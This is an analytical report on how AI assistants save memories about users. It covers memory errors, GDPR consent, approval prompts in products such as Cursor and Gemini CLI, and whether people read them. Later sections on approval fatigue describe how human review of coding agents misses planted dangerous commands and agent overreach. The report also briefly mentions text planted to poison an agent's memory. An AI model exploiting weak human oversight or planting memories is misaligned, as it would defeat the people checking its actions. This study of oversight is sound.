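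*MemGuard* also examines which wrong answers begin at capture, using a set of long conversations called LoCoMo. When the conversation contained the right answer but the assistant got it wrong, about 64% of the errors arose in retrieval, when the system failed to find or favour the right entry. When the conversation contained no answer and the assistant replied anyway instead of admitting that it didn't know, 97.7% of the errors began at the writing stage, where something unsupported had entered memory. An example of this second kind is answering "gluten intolerance" when asked about the medical conditions of a user who has never mentioned one. The percentages are shares of wrong answers, so they don't give the proportion of stored entries that are false.

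Stricter criteria for saving memories can reduce such errors, but more that is worth saving will be missed. Before *Jarvis*, the voice assistant from earlier, adds anything to the user's profile, a model scores whether the user openly said something lasting about themselves or asked for it to be saved. The entry is saved only if the score is at least 0.8. "Keep forty as my usual limit" passes, while the gluten remark should fail because nothing in it suggests a lasting fact.

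### An entry can lack support and still be true

Dash and colleagues summarise their accuracy findings more favourably than the HaluMem results would suggest, reporting that 84% of memories are "directly grounded in user context". That figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's history, not the share of entries that are correct. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered the write, the average was 47%.

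Word overlap can reveal little about whether a memory is accurate. The false entry "User is gluten intolerant" shares only the word "gluten" with the original remark, so it would score one in four. Compared with months of chats, it would score three in four, because "user" and "is" are bound to appear somewhere. The only missing word would be "intolerant", which is the word that makes the entry false. The history used for the 84% figure also contains memories that ChatGPT had already written, so an earlier mistake can make a later one look well supported.

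In another, more informative test, the researchers had GPT-4o rate how well each entry followed from the user's messages and earlier memories. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Two researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with about 94% of them.

Some of those entries may still be right. In one case, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. GPT-4o rated the entry unsupported because it had not seen the file, which may well have contained the name. In another, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That entry was rated "weakly supported". It is a guess, since the request might have been for a friend's party, but most people who ask for bands like Nirvana probably do like Nirvana.

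A highly rated entry can also be false. The test compares entries with what the user said, so "User is avoiding gluten" would get the top rating on the day of the remark, even if the user's situation changed and the entry was false three weeks later. People also joke, exaggerate and get facts about themselves wrong. Checking entries against the conversation can catch inventions like coeliac disease, but not facts that are no longer true.

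### Does switching memory on cover every write?

Even when a saved entry is accurate, the user may not have given permission to save it. One view is that turning memory on means agreeing to what it does, including saves the user never sees. The other is that sensitive facts need separate consent. The GDPR partly supports both views.

Article 4 of the GDPR requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under the law's preamble, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity don't count. So where memory is on by default, a user who has never opened the settings has not consented in this sense. A memory write can still be lawful, because consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds. A company can also rely on needing the data to provide a service the user signed up for, or on its legitimate interests, if the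 user's interests don't outweigh them. For a preference such as short answers, one of these grounds may be enough.

Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data, which includes health data, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent for specified purposes but not a company's legitimate interests. If an assistant saves "User is gluten intolerant", a default setting would not be enough to justify it, and the company would need to show that an exception applies.

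Supporters of consent to the whole feature can argue that explicit consent need not mean consent to each fact. The preamble says consent should cover all processing for the same purpose, and "making later answers more personal" is arguably a single purpose. It also says requests for consent should not needlessly disrupt the service. Article 7 requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, which a single switch achieves. The company usually keeps the chat itself, so a memory entry may contain nothing it didn't already have.

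The objection is that the entry makes the fact available in new settings. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where someone shared it. A person who asks about a fever expects the answer to use that detail, but may not expect it to shape a later conversation about work or appear on a screen the family shares. Someone who turned memory on so that a coding assistant would remember their formatting rules could hardly have given "informed" or "specific" agreement to this.

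Permission by category is a compromise between the two. The researchers propose letting people allow memory for formatting and scheduling while blocking it for health, finances and precise location. Claude's separate setting for sensitive topics already works roughly like this. A user who turns it on has made a choice about sensitive information, which is closer to what Article 9 of the GDPR describes than a general memory switch is. Most participants in the larger audit live under other laws, such as India's DPDP Act and Brazil's LGPD, but the same choice would be useful to them.

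Dash and colleagues suggest acting before the user sends the message. Their tool predicts what ChatGPT might remember and offers a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the rewritten versions revealed less about the user. Rewording keeps a fact out of memory without relying on the company's settings. But the user has to treat each personal remark as something that might be saved, and the assistant can't use the fact even in the current conversation.

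Consent by category also falls short when the assistant infers facts about a user. Users can agree in advance to the storage of health facts they disclose, but they can't meaningfully agree to a diagnosis they never gave. Turning on sensitive topics doesn't tell them that the assistant has recorded them as gluten intolerant.

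## Notices, undo and approval before saving

Users can catch an invented diagnosis only if they see it. They can reject it if the assistant asks for approval before saving, or undo the write if a notice appears afterward.

### What a notice contains

Notices tend to be short. ChatGPT's "Memory updated" and Claude Code's "Saved 2 memories" both omit the stored text. A user who has just mentioned a two-week test of a gluten-free diet has to open the memory list to see whether ChatGPT recorded the test or an intolerance. A notice such as "Memory saved: User is gluten intolerant" would let the user spot the mistake without opening the list.

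When an AI assistant gives no notice, a user may not be able to tell whether it saved nothing or saved a memory without showing it. This happened to organic_battery, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In a mid-2025 post on the company's forum, *Unable to view or manage memories and no notifications*, the user complained that Cursor never announced new memories and that its list of saved memories read "No Memories Yet" even after long sessions. In Windsurf, a rival editor, the user had relied on such notices as a cue to have the AI update the project's documentation. A staff member replied that Cursor does show an alert, at the bottom left, when it creates a memory.

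A notice comes after the write, so the entry can cause errors in every conversation that loads it until the user deletes it. If the user misses the notice, this can continue indefinitely. Deleting the entry later doesn't change the answers the assistant has already given, or a shopping list someone made from them.

### What undo has to restore

Users can undo a saved memory in ChatGPT by deleting it in the settings or asking ChatGPT to forget it. OpenAI warns that deletions may not take effect immediately, and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Deleting the chat that a memory came from doesn't delete the memory.

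Deleting an entry undoes a write only if the write just added that entry. Suppose the system wrongly replaced "Eats everything" with "User is gluten intolerant". If the user deletes the new entry, the assistant has neither, although the old one was correct. A full undo needs a copy of the earlier state. ChatGPT offers version history for saved memories on some plans and platforms. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of all changes for developers who build agents on its service. The log records which agent and session each memory came from, and lets developers roll back.

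Such a log also helps with errors that come in groups. Someone who finds the gluten entry can look up what else the agent saved in the same session. This search would miss the entry about gluten-free bakeries, because the agent wrote it weeks later, after the user had followed its advice.

A system can also combine undo with approval. In a tutorial from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, an agent proposes documents to add to a searchable store and waits for the user to approve each one. The software records every call the agent makes, so it can reverse an approved save. This is useful because people sometimes notice a bad entry only after it has affected an answer.

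### From pending to saved

Software that requires approval before saving keeps a candidate memory separate from live memory until someone approves or rejects it, much like the quarantine Ding and colleagues recommend. Odin AI's *Memory*, the manual for a platform on which companies build agents, describes one such process. The agent analyses each message in the background, checks any candidate memory against existing ones, gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1 and marks it "pending". A reviewer sees the candidate, the score and the message that triggered it, and clicks "Approve" or "Reject". The software archives rejected candidates and adds approved ones to the agent's instructions in every later conversation with that user.

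Showing the original message beside the proposed memory helps reviewers catch errors. A reviewer who sees "I'm avoiding gluten for two weeks for a test" next to "User is gluten intolerant" can easily spot the mismatch. But if they can only approve or reject the entry, they must either save a false claim or lose the accurate information. An edit button would let them change the entry to "Avoiding gluten for two weeks for a test". Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, lets users edit a suggestion before saving it, dismiss it, or ask for a new version. TOW, whose workspace software also asks people to review proposed memories, advises them to edit the wording when the subject is important, because generated text "may overstate certainty or miss context".

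Approval can also make a temporary fact permanent. In Odin AI's example, a user says, "We're launching our product next month", and the agent proposes the entry "User has product launch deadline next month requiring quick turnaround", with a confidence of 0.85. A reviewer could reasonably approve it, since it matches the message. But Odin AI's approved memories don't expire, so a year later the agent would still have a note about a launch next month. The entry needed a date, and neither the score nor the source message would prompt a reviewer to add one.

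Odin AI rejects a pending memory if the user doesn't respond to it within seven days. This keeps out false entries that nobody looked at but also discards true ones. Google's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature of Gemini CLI, its command-line coding assistant, that is off by default. The feature looks through old sessions in the background and puts its proposals in an inbox. Proposals that the user ignores stay there, even after the user turns the feature off, but they don't affect the agent.

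**The current session.** A pending memory has no effect as a memory, but the remark behind it stays in the conversation, so declining the memory protects only later conversations. If a user declines "User is gluten intolerant", the assistant can still suggest gluten-free recipes for the rest of that chat, and might even repeat the wrong diagnosis. An approval can take effect sooner. Gemini CLI reloads memory in the current session when the user applies a memory update. Odin AI loads approved memories when a conversation starts, so a user who approves one halfway through a chat may not see any difference until the next.

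### Who approves, and when approval is a setting

The person who approves a memory may not be the person it describes. Automation Anywhere's *Agent Memory Overview* describes almost the same process as Odin AI's, including the seven-day limit, except that administrators review the entries. An administrator can reject an entry that is irrelevant or breaks company policy, but is unlikely to know whether a colleague is gluten intolerant or prefers bullet points.

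Administrators are better judges of facts about the company. The software maker Sema4.ai lets a team share memories such as "Our fiscal year ends June 30" with every agent in its workspace. According to its guide *Author shared memories*, any member can propose an entry, but only builders (the people who set up agents) and administrators can approve one. Whoever proposed an entry can withdraw it. Deletions go through the same review, so an agent can't remove a shared fact on its own. A live memory is labeled "Manual" if a person wrote it, or "Learned" if the agent proposed it and a reviewer approved it.

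Sema4.ai requires review only for memories that will reach other projects. According to *Project memories*, a builder can write a project's own memories directly or through the agent, and changes take effect immediately. Ordinary members can't change these memories, and the agent can't save one during a member's conversation. Kindo, another supplier of business agents, also restricts shared memory. An agent's memory of its work with one person can surface when someone else uses that agent, so Kindo keeps this memory off until both the organisation's administrator and the agent's author turn it on.

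| Product | Who decides | If nobody acts | When an approved memory takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odin AI | The user or an administrator | The software rejects the candidate after seven days | When the user next starts a conversation |
| Automation Anywhere | An administrator | The software rejects the candidate after seven days | When the user next talks to the agent |
| Google's Gemini CLI | The user | The candidate stays in the inbox | In the current session |
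| Sema4.ai, shared memories | A builder or administrator | The candidate waits in the queue, with no stated time limit | At once, wherever it is relevant |

In some products the user can turn approval off. Odin AI has an "Auto Approve" setting, which is off by default, and warns that it bypasses review. Even so, Odin AI suggests that customers with too many pending memories turn it on for high-confidence ones, as well as review more regularly and make detection less sensitive. *How we built Agent Builder's memory system* (Chase, 2026) presents LangChain's Agent Builder as a way to build agents without writing code. Every memory edit in Agent Builder needs explicit approval unless the user turns this off, according to Blockchain.News' *LangChain Reveals Memory Architecture Behind Agent Builder Platform*. LangChain requires approval for security, because an agent that reads emails or web pages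 may come across text written to plant a memory.

Other products ask for approval once, for the whole memory feature. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, creates memory files from earlier sessions in the background after a user turns on memory, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Replit, an online coding service, also has users opt in to memory, and lets them view and edit the resulting file. Codex users can also open their memory files to see what was saved.

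### Cursor: approval added, then the list removed

Within weeks of launching its memory feature, Cursor added a step for users to approve memories before they were saved. By the end of that year, users could no longer find the memories they had approved.

Cursor 0.51 included an early form of the feature, with a setting described as "Automatically create user rules based on your chats". The first objections, in the forum thread *0.51*, were about storage. Cursor kept the memories on its own servers, and several developers wrote that their agreements with clients or employers prohibited this. In mid-2025, version 1.0 introduced memories as an opt-in beta (*Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*). A second model extracted what seemed worth keeping from the chat in the background, and the agent itself could save information on request or when it judged the information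 important.

Cursor 1.2, in use by early July, made memories generally available. Cursor announced in *Agent Planning, Better Context & Faster Tab* that it had "introduced user approvals for background-generated memories to preserve trust". According to the forum announcement, *Cursor 1.2*, users could edit and approve memories before the agent used them.

One of the first descriptions of Cursor's approval prompt came from a user, bulawow, in the forum thread *Memories on start up?*. When bulawow opened the program, a pop-up at the bottom left described a memory and offered a choice to accept or deny it. bulawow accepted, and Cursor saved it. Another forum member reproduced the problem and reported that the pop-up appeared whenever someone opened a new window, when it should have appeared as the memory was created. Users were therefore judging memories without the conversations they came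 from.

Even a user who read the prompt carefully could misunderstand what they were approving. *Rules vs. Memories and Global vs. Project* describes a Cursor user who had approved memories "when asked", when Cursor's documentation described memories as specific to a project. The user then found many of them in the settings for every project, and blamed them when the agent tried to use SQLite, which belonged to one project, in another that ran on SQL Server. This is one person's diagnosis, though a second user agreed that memories weren't staying within their projects. The first user wished Cursor had asked whether each memory should apply everywhere. Since a memory like "Use SQLite" may suit only one project, a prompt needs to show where the memory will apply as well as its text.

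In November 2025, memories disappeared from Cursor's settings with version 2.1. The release notes, *Improved Plan Mode, AI Code Review in Editor, and Instant Grep*, mention the removal of custom modes but not of memories, and users found out on their own. In *Memories not showing*, someone asked the agent to remember something, clicked the "View Memories" link, and found nothing there. In *Are my memories gone?* (2025), a user who had created a memory each time the AI made a mistake regarded the collection as a competitive advantage.

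Cursor's staff gave conflicting answers about what the company had removed:

- In November, replies in both of those threads said that Cursor had removed the feature, one of them adding "intentionally". Staff advised users to export their memories and turn them into rules, the instruction files that people write themselves.
- Around the new year, a reply in *Can't clear memories* said that the company had removed the feature, but also that "it still works, just without a UI".
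- In January 2026, a reply in *Memory tool dissapeared* said that the feature "hasn't been removed" and that only the interface for managing it had gone.

Users' experience fits the later replies better, at least for old memories. The person who started the thread *Can't clear memories* was on version 2.2, and the agent could still list 32 memories. Another user in the thread had to tell the agent at the start of every chat to ignore old ones. Staff suggested asking the agent to delete them all, but the agent answered that it had no tool for this, though agents aren't always right about their own tools. The next suggestion, which worked, was to go back to version 2.0.77, delete the memories in its settings and then update again.

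None of these replies gives a reason for the change. The user who posted *Are my memories gone?* eventually moved everything into rule files and could "see the reasoning", which they guessed was that memories had been almost the same thing as rule files.

After the list was removed and before there was a workaround, the people in *Can't clear memories* had less control than a ChatGPT user who had never approved a memory but could open a list and delete entries. Approval applies only when a memory is saved, so if a memory approved in July is wrong by December, the user still needs a way to see and remove it.

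### Augment Code: from a raw file to a review screen

Augment Code, which also makes a coding agent, at first had its agents save memories silently, and users could check them only by opening the raw memory file. Unnecessary and low-quality entries piled up. The company's *How we built Memory Review* (2025) reports that both customers and its own teams complained about these entries and about their lack of control.

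In September 2025 the company released Memory Review. When the agent judges something worth keeping, such as a decision made during debugging, it drafts a memory. The summary at the end of the agent's turn includes a button labeled "1 Pending Memory". Clicking it opens a review screen inside the chat, where the user can approve, edit or discard the memory. An approved memory goes into the workspace's long-term memory.

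Augment Code writes that creating memories was easier than showing them without disrupting the user's work. Unlike Cursor's pop-up, its button is unobtrusive, so a user can finish a task before looking at it, and it sits beside the conversation that produced the memory. It is also easy to overlook. Augment Code's *Agent Memory Review* (2025) recommends the feature to "power users who want to actively curate" memories, so the company may not have expected everyone to click the button. Neither announcement explains what happens to a pending memory that nobody opens or gives figures for how many memories users approve, edit or discard. The announcements are good evidence of why the company changed its design, but they don't show whether memories improved.

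As of June 2026, a guide from Augment Code still described the agent's memory as "auto-captured memories with human curation". This suggests the company hadn't gone back to capturing memories without review, though "curation" could also mean tidying the file afterwards. Cognition's Devin had suggested additions to a store called Knowledge since 2024, but the company's *Knowledge Onboarding* now describes Knowledge as deprecated and says its contents are being moved to Skills, another format for reusable instructions.

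### Why a rewritten summary has nothing to approve

Cursor and Augment Code could ask for approval because their software produced one memory at a time. In terms of the update rule, if c is the candidate and the user confirms it, then

M(t+1) = M(t) + c

Everything else in memory stays as it was, so a user who has approved each entry has approved the whole store. Background synthesis works more like

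M(t+1) = S(H(t))

where H(t) is all the material the process can draw on, including past chats and earlier memories, and S is the process that turns it into a new summary. This rule contains no c.

An assistant could still ask the user to approve the difference between the old summary and the new one, but rewriting changes entries the user has already approved. Suppose the user approves "Avoided gluten for two weeks in March for a test". The next rewrite combines this with three recipe requests and produces "Prefers gluten-free food". The user never approved that sentence, which leaves out the dates that made the original true.

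Consolidating memories can broaden what they cover, even when it improves them. According to Blockchain.News, LangChain found that its agents were good at adding information but poor at generalising from it. One email assistant listed every vendor to ignore, when "ignore all cold outreach" would have covered them. The general rule is simpler, but it also hides emails from companies the user has never heard of, so a user who approved each vendor individually has not approved the rule.

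The software could ask the user to approve only edits that change a memory's meaning, but then a model has to decide which edits do. It could make the same mistake as in the rewrite and treat "Prefers gluten-free food" as a shorter version of what the user had already approved.

Gemini CLI avoids this difficulty, even though it extracts memories in the background, because the extraction process can't edit live memory. The process considers only sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages. It puts a patch, a file listing the exact lines to add or remove, in an inbox, and memory stays unchanged until the user applies the patch. Google also instructs the process to propose nothing unless the evidence is strong, so many runs leave the inbox empty. The drawback is that memory goes out of date when the user neglects the inbox. The user also sees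 the proposed change hours or days after the session, and Google doesn't mention showing the conversation beside it.

Approval is meaningful only if the user sees the same text that the model will use, and with ChatGPT's improved memory the two can differ. OpenAI describes the summary as only "a high-level view", so a user who approved every word of it would still not have approved everything the assistant remembers.

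OpenAI also lets users intervene at other points. After an answer, they may be able to open a source that contributed to it and mark it as irrelevant. Before a conversation, they can choose a temporary chat, which doesn't create or update memories unless they later save it as a regular chat. They can also lock an existing chat so that ChatGPT won't use new messages there to personalise other chats. Limiting what ChatGPT can read suits background synthesis better than approving what it writes, because the limits still apply each time it rewrites the summary. But users have to think of these controls in time. Someone who mentions the gluten test halfway through an ordinary chat can lock the chat afterwards, but this doesn't remove what ChatGPT has already remembered from it.

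## What asking costs, and whether people read the prompts

An approval prompt takes some of the user's attention every time it appears, and it protects them only if they read it. Whether prompts are worthwhile therefore depends on how often the assistant asks and how people respond to being interrupted.

### How often an assistant would ask

The two audits of ChatGPT histories allow a rough estimate of how often an assistant would ask, if it proposed the same memories that ChatGPT saved by itself. Dash and colleagues' logs contain about one write per eleven turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. That rate comes from 22,971 turns, all in the 1,058 conversations where ChatGPT saved something. Users would have seen no prompts in their other conversations, so the rate over all their chats must be lower.

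*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports 7,051 writes and 1,086,489 user messages across whole histories, or one write per 154 messages. However, the messages came from all 1,057 participants, while the writes came from only 766 of them. If the other 291 sent as many messages on average as everyone else, the users who had memories got one write per 112 messages. The 291 probably sent fewer, because light users give ChatGPT less to save, so the figure for users who had memories is probably between 112 and 154.

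The researchers may also have undercounted writes. They grouped memory entries by conversation and report that each entry belongs to a unique conversation, which could mean that they merged several writes from the same chat. In Dash and colleagues' logs, conversations with any writes had almost two on average. Correcting by that average would bring the rate to roughly one in 60.

| Basis of the estimate | Messages per write | Prompts for someone who sends 20 messages a day |
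|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues, only chats with a write | 11 | Nearly two a day |
| *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, all users | 154 | One every eight days |
| The same data, only users with memories | 112 | One every five or six days |
| The same data, if the researchers merged writes | About 60 | One every three days |
| Mem0 in the HaluMem test | Fewer than 2 | More than ten a day |

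A chat assistant as selective as ChatGPT would therefore ask for approval at most a couple of times on a busy day. One that proposed memories as often as Mem0 would ask after every other message, and few people would put up with that for long.

### Do people see the messages?

For *Ghost of the past*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 people on a Chinese university campus, 39 of whom had used ChatGPT. Thirty were unaware of the notification that something had been added to memory, and 35 had never opened the panel that lists memories. Of the five who had, three deleted everything in it and two kept everything, so none of the 40 had decided entry by entry what to keep.

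The 30 is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper is dated 2023, but ChatGPT had no memory then, and the paper cites OpenAI's announcement with an access date of September 12, 2024. OpenAI began testing memory with a small group only in February 2024, so some of the 40 may not have had the feature when they were interviewed. ChatGPT also doesn't always show the notice. The study therefore shows that few of these users knew about memory, but it doesn't measure how many people overlook a notice that is on their screen.

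For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, most of them students. One knew that ChatGPT announces its memory updates but had never opened the list. Another wasn't sure a memory function existed. Several wanted to be asked. One hoped to "decide whether to add after generation", and another imagined a warning icon that would show a change to an existing memory and ask whether to accept it. The researchers recommend holding new memories as pending until the user reviews them, but warn that more control can bring more mental effort and "privacy fatigue".

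Interviewees can easily say they would like to be asked, because they don't have to answer the prompts. Other users want less work. In *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 15 participants preferred setting one standing rule to managing memories one by one.

*Ghost of the past* also cites older figures on how many people read privacy policies. In 2002, 0.3% of Yahoo's users read its policy, rising to 1% after a public controversy about it. In an experiment with a made-up search engine, none of the 120 participants opened the policy. Both policies sat behind a link. People would probably read a prompt more often if it showed the whole memory on the screen, but a notice such as "Saved 2 memories" also hides the content behind a click.

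### A pop-up in a five-day study

The same team then tested whether people would respond to a more insistent notice. They built a browser plug-in that appeared after each message and listed private facts that a model could infer from the user's chats and memories. Sensitive facts appeared in red and milder ones in blue, and clicking on a fact showed the words that revealed it. Thirty-six people used the plug-in for five days of work, study and everyday tasks. They also spent five days with a replica of ChatGPT's memory feature and five with a version that had no automatic memory, only a clipboard.

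With the pop-up, people changed or deleted stored text more often than with the copy of ChatGPT, and 29 of the 36 said it made them more aware of private information. Handling privacy took about 30 seconds per task, against 24 with the ChatGPT copy, and a whole task took 460 seconds on average, against 426. The difference in total time was not statistically significant, but a study of 36 people could easily have missed a real increase of half a minute.

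The researchers also paid the participants, recorded them on video and interviewed them about memory after the first and fifth days, so the participants had good reason to take the pop-up seriously. Even so, clicks on the listed facts rose at first and then fell. The researchers think the users had brought their private information under control by then. Habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more they see it, would produce the same curve, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

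### What coding agents show about approval

Coding agents have produced much larger numbers because they ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, as evidence that they do push back on some things. But people reject a plan because they want a different one, and they have few such preferences about routine commands.

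A better test is to plant a bad request and see who refuses it. Anthropic paid a research vendor to run such a test with 1,053 people recruited for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

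The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue. However, fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the low total, since about 83% of people approved the dangerous command even near the start. They may have already formed the habit of approving prompts in earlier work. Working in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose, could also have made them careless. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, since it published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

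People did better in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people respond when an agent tries to go further than it should. Participants who had to approve actions as they came up approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, so they stopped about 60%. Participants who wrote their own permission rules in advance approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts. The researchers caution that the gap doesn't show that writing rules made anyone less careful, because the rules determined which actions led to a prompt. These results come from an exploratory analysis of seven actions. Across these results and Anthropic's, people caught between 5% and 60% of bad requests.

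Some of the difference may come from what the prompts display. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, which can be hard to judge even for someone who reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports about agents and files, gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed in 105 of the reports. In 31 the prompt gave too little information, and in 80 the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

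Asking too often also leads people to turn the prompts off. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts disabled.

### From commands to memories

None of these experiments involved memories, but some of the findings should still apply. A memory prompt also interrupts someone who is trying to get something done. Saying yes is a quick way to make it go away, and most earlier prompts will have been fine to accept.

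Memory prompts would be much rarer than permission prompts. Anthropic describes dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. At ChatGPT's highest estimated rate of one memory write per eleven messages, a user would have to send 550 messages to see 50 memory prompts. The drop to 5% that Anthropic measured within a session is therefore unlikely to occur in one sitting. Users could still form the habit over months or bring it from other software.

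Memory prompts are also easier to judge than prompts to approve shell commands. A user who reads "User is gluten intolerant" knows better than anyone whether it is true, while a developer has to work out what a long command would do.

On the other hand, a bad memory looks less alarming than a dangerous command. Anthropic's testers missed commands that were clearly dangerous, while a false memory often differs from the truth by only a word or two. Someone who said "I'm avoiding gluten for two weeks for a test" may glance at "User is gluten intolerant", recognise the subject and click yes. Approving it seems harmless, since the worst result is an unnecessary gluten-free recipe months later.

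Refusing a command may also hold up a developer's task or lead the agent to look for another way to do it, whereas declining a memory doesn't delay the answer. That makes it easier for users to say no, but also easier to ignore the question. These differences could raise or lower the share of bad memories that users catch, so the results for commands are a poor guide to the exact figure.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

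How large that share must be can be worked out by comparing an assistant that asks with one that saves silently. Six quantities matter for each candidate memory:

- q is the chance that the candidate is bad.
- c is the chance that the user catches a bad one.
- H is the harm a bad one does if the assistant saves it.
- f is the chance that the user refuses a good one.
- V is the value of a good one.
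- k is the cost of the prompt, including the interruption.

If the assistant saves silently, good candidates bring V and bad ones cost H, so the average result is

(1−q)V − qH

If it asks, the user loses some good candidates and blocks some bad ones, and pays k every time:

(1−q)(1−f)V − q(1−c)H − k

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves qcH − (1−q)fV − k. Asking is better when this is positive, which means

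qcH > k + (1−q)fV

The left side is the harm that the prompt prevents. The right side is the attention it uses plus the good memories it loses.

Suppose one candidate in ten is bad (q = 0.1), a bad memory wastes 20 minutes of the user's time over its life (H = 20), and a good one saves two minutes (V = 2). The user refuses 5% of good candidates (f = 0.05), and each prompt takes half a minute (k = 0.5). The right side is then 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.59, and the left side is 2c. Asking is worthwhile if the user catches half of the bad candidates, which makes the left side 1.0, but not if the user catches only a fifth, which makes it 0.4. The two sides are equal when c is just under 30%.

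The catch rates from the coding studies fall on both sides of that line. Asking would be clearly better at 60%, slightly better at 33%, and worse at Anthropic's 13.6%.

There is some evidence for q. GPT-4o rated 9% of the entries in Dash and colleagues' data as weakly supported or worse, and nearly two-fifths of what the best system in HaluMem saved was wrong. The value of f is a guess, but Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts of any kind, so they can't be refusing many good ones. H varies most, since a wrong guess that someone likes Nirvana does almost no harm, while a false medical entry could do a great deal. The next table gives the catch rate above which asking is better than saving silently, with f, V and k as before.

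| Share of candidates that are bad | Harm of 5 minutes | Harm of 20 minutes | Harm of 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Asking never wins | 60% | 12% |
| 10% | Asking never wins | 30% | 6% |
| 40% | 28% | 7% | 1.4% |

Asking for approval is worthwhile when a mistaken memory would have serious consequences, even if the user is inattentive, but may not be when the consequences are trivial, even if the user would catch every error. This is the main reason to ask about some candidate memories and not others.

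With the numbers in the worked example, silent saving gives a net 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 minutes per candidate, slightly worse than having no automatic memory. Asking beats both only if the user catches at least about 40% of the bad candidates. If the software treats an unanswered prompt as a refusal, as Odin AI's does after seven days, a user who ignores every prompt ends up with no automatic memory.

Asking has to catch more bad entries to be worthwhile when the alternative is a notice. If a notice takes no effort from the user and leads them to delete some share n of the bad entries before those entries do harm, asking has to catch a share of at least n + 0.295. For example, if one in five users would act on a notice, asking has to catch about 50% of bad entries.

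Someone who approves without reading spends perhaps two seconds instead of thirty, so a low c tends to come with a low k. If k is 0.05 and the user never refuses a good candidate, the break-even catch rate drops to 2.5%, and even careless clicking has a small net benefit. But this assumes that a bad memory does the same harm whether or not someone approved it. A system that follows Du's advice and ranks the user's statements above its own inferences might treat an approved entry as the user's word. A mistake the user approved without reading would then be harder to correct than one saved silently.

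A designer can't tell from the approval rate whether a prompt is worth having. In the worked example, users approve 90.5% of prompts when they catch half the bad candidates, and 93.5% when they catch a fifth. The prompt is worth having in the first case and wastes time in the second, but a small change in the quality of the candidates could hide the three-point difference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, so a system that uses past approvals to decide what to allow in future may be learning from people who weren't paying attention. A memory system that stopped asking after a long run of approvals could make the same mistake.

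### When prompts multiply

So far c has been fixed, but Anthropic's test suggests that it falls as people see more prompts. Suppose that a user catches half of the bad candidates at first, and that each prompt lowers the catch rate by one percentage point. With the other numbers unchanged, the first prompt gains 0.41 minutes over silent saving, and each later one gains 0.02 minutes less than the one before. The 21st prompt still gains slightly, and the 22nd loses. By the 42nd prompt the losses cancel the earlier gains, leaving the user no better off than with silent saving.

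How soon this happens depends on how often the system prompts. Someone who sends 20 messages a day would see 42 prompts in about three weeks at one write every 11 messages, in most of a year at one every 154, and in about four days at Mem0's rate. If attention recovers between prompts, the decline might never happen with systems that prompt less often. Anthropic measured the decline within single sessions, so its data don't show how much attention recovers overnight.

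Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a similar decline for coding agents. The reviewer's reliability r after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. Turan combined this with a model that scored the risk of 125 agent actions and asked the reviewer only about those above a threshold. At that capacity, the safest policy was to ask about 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about all of them let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best share to ask about was 72%.

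These figures follow from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from people, as the paper acknowledges. The curve also starts with a perfect reviewer, but Anthropic's testers caught about 17% when fresh. If people start that low, extra prompts have less attention to wear out, and there is more reason to improve the prompt itself.

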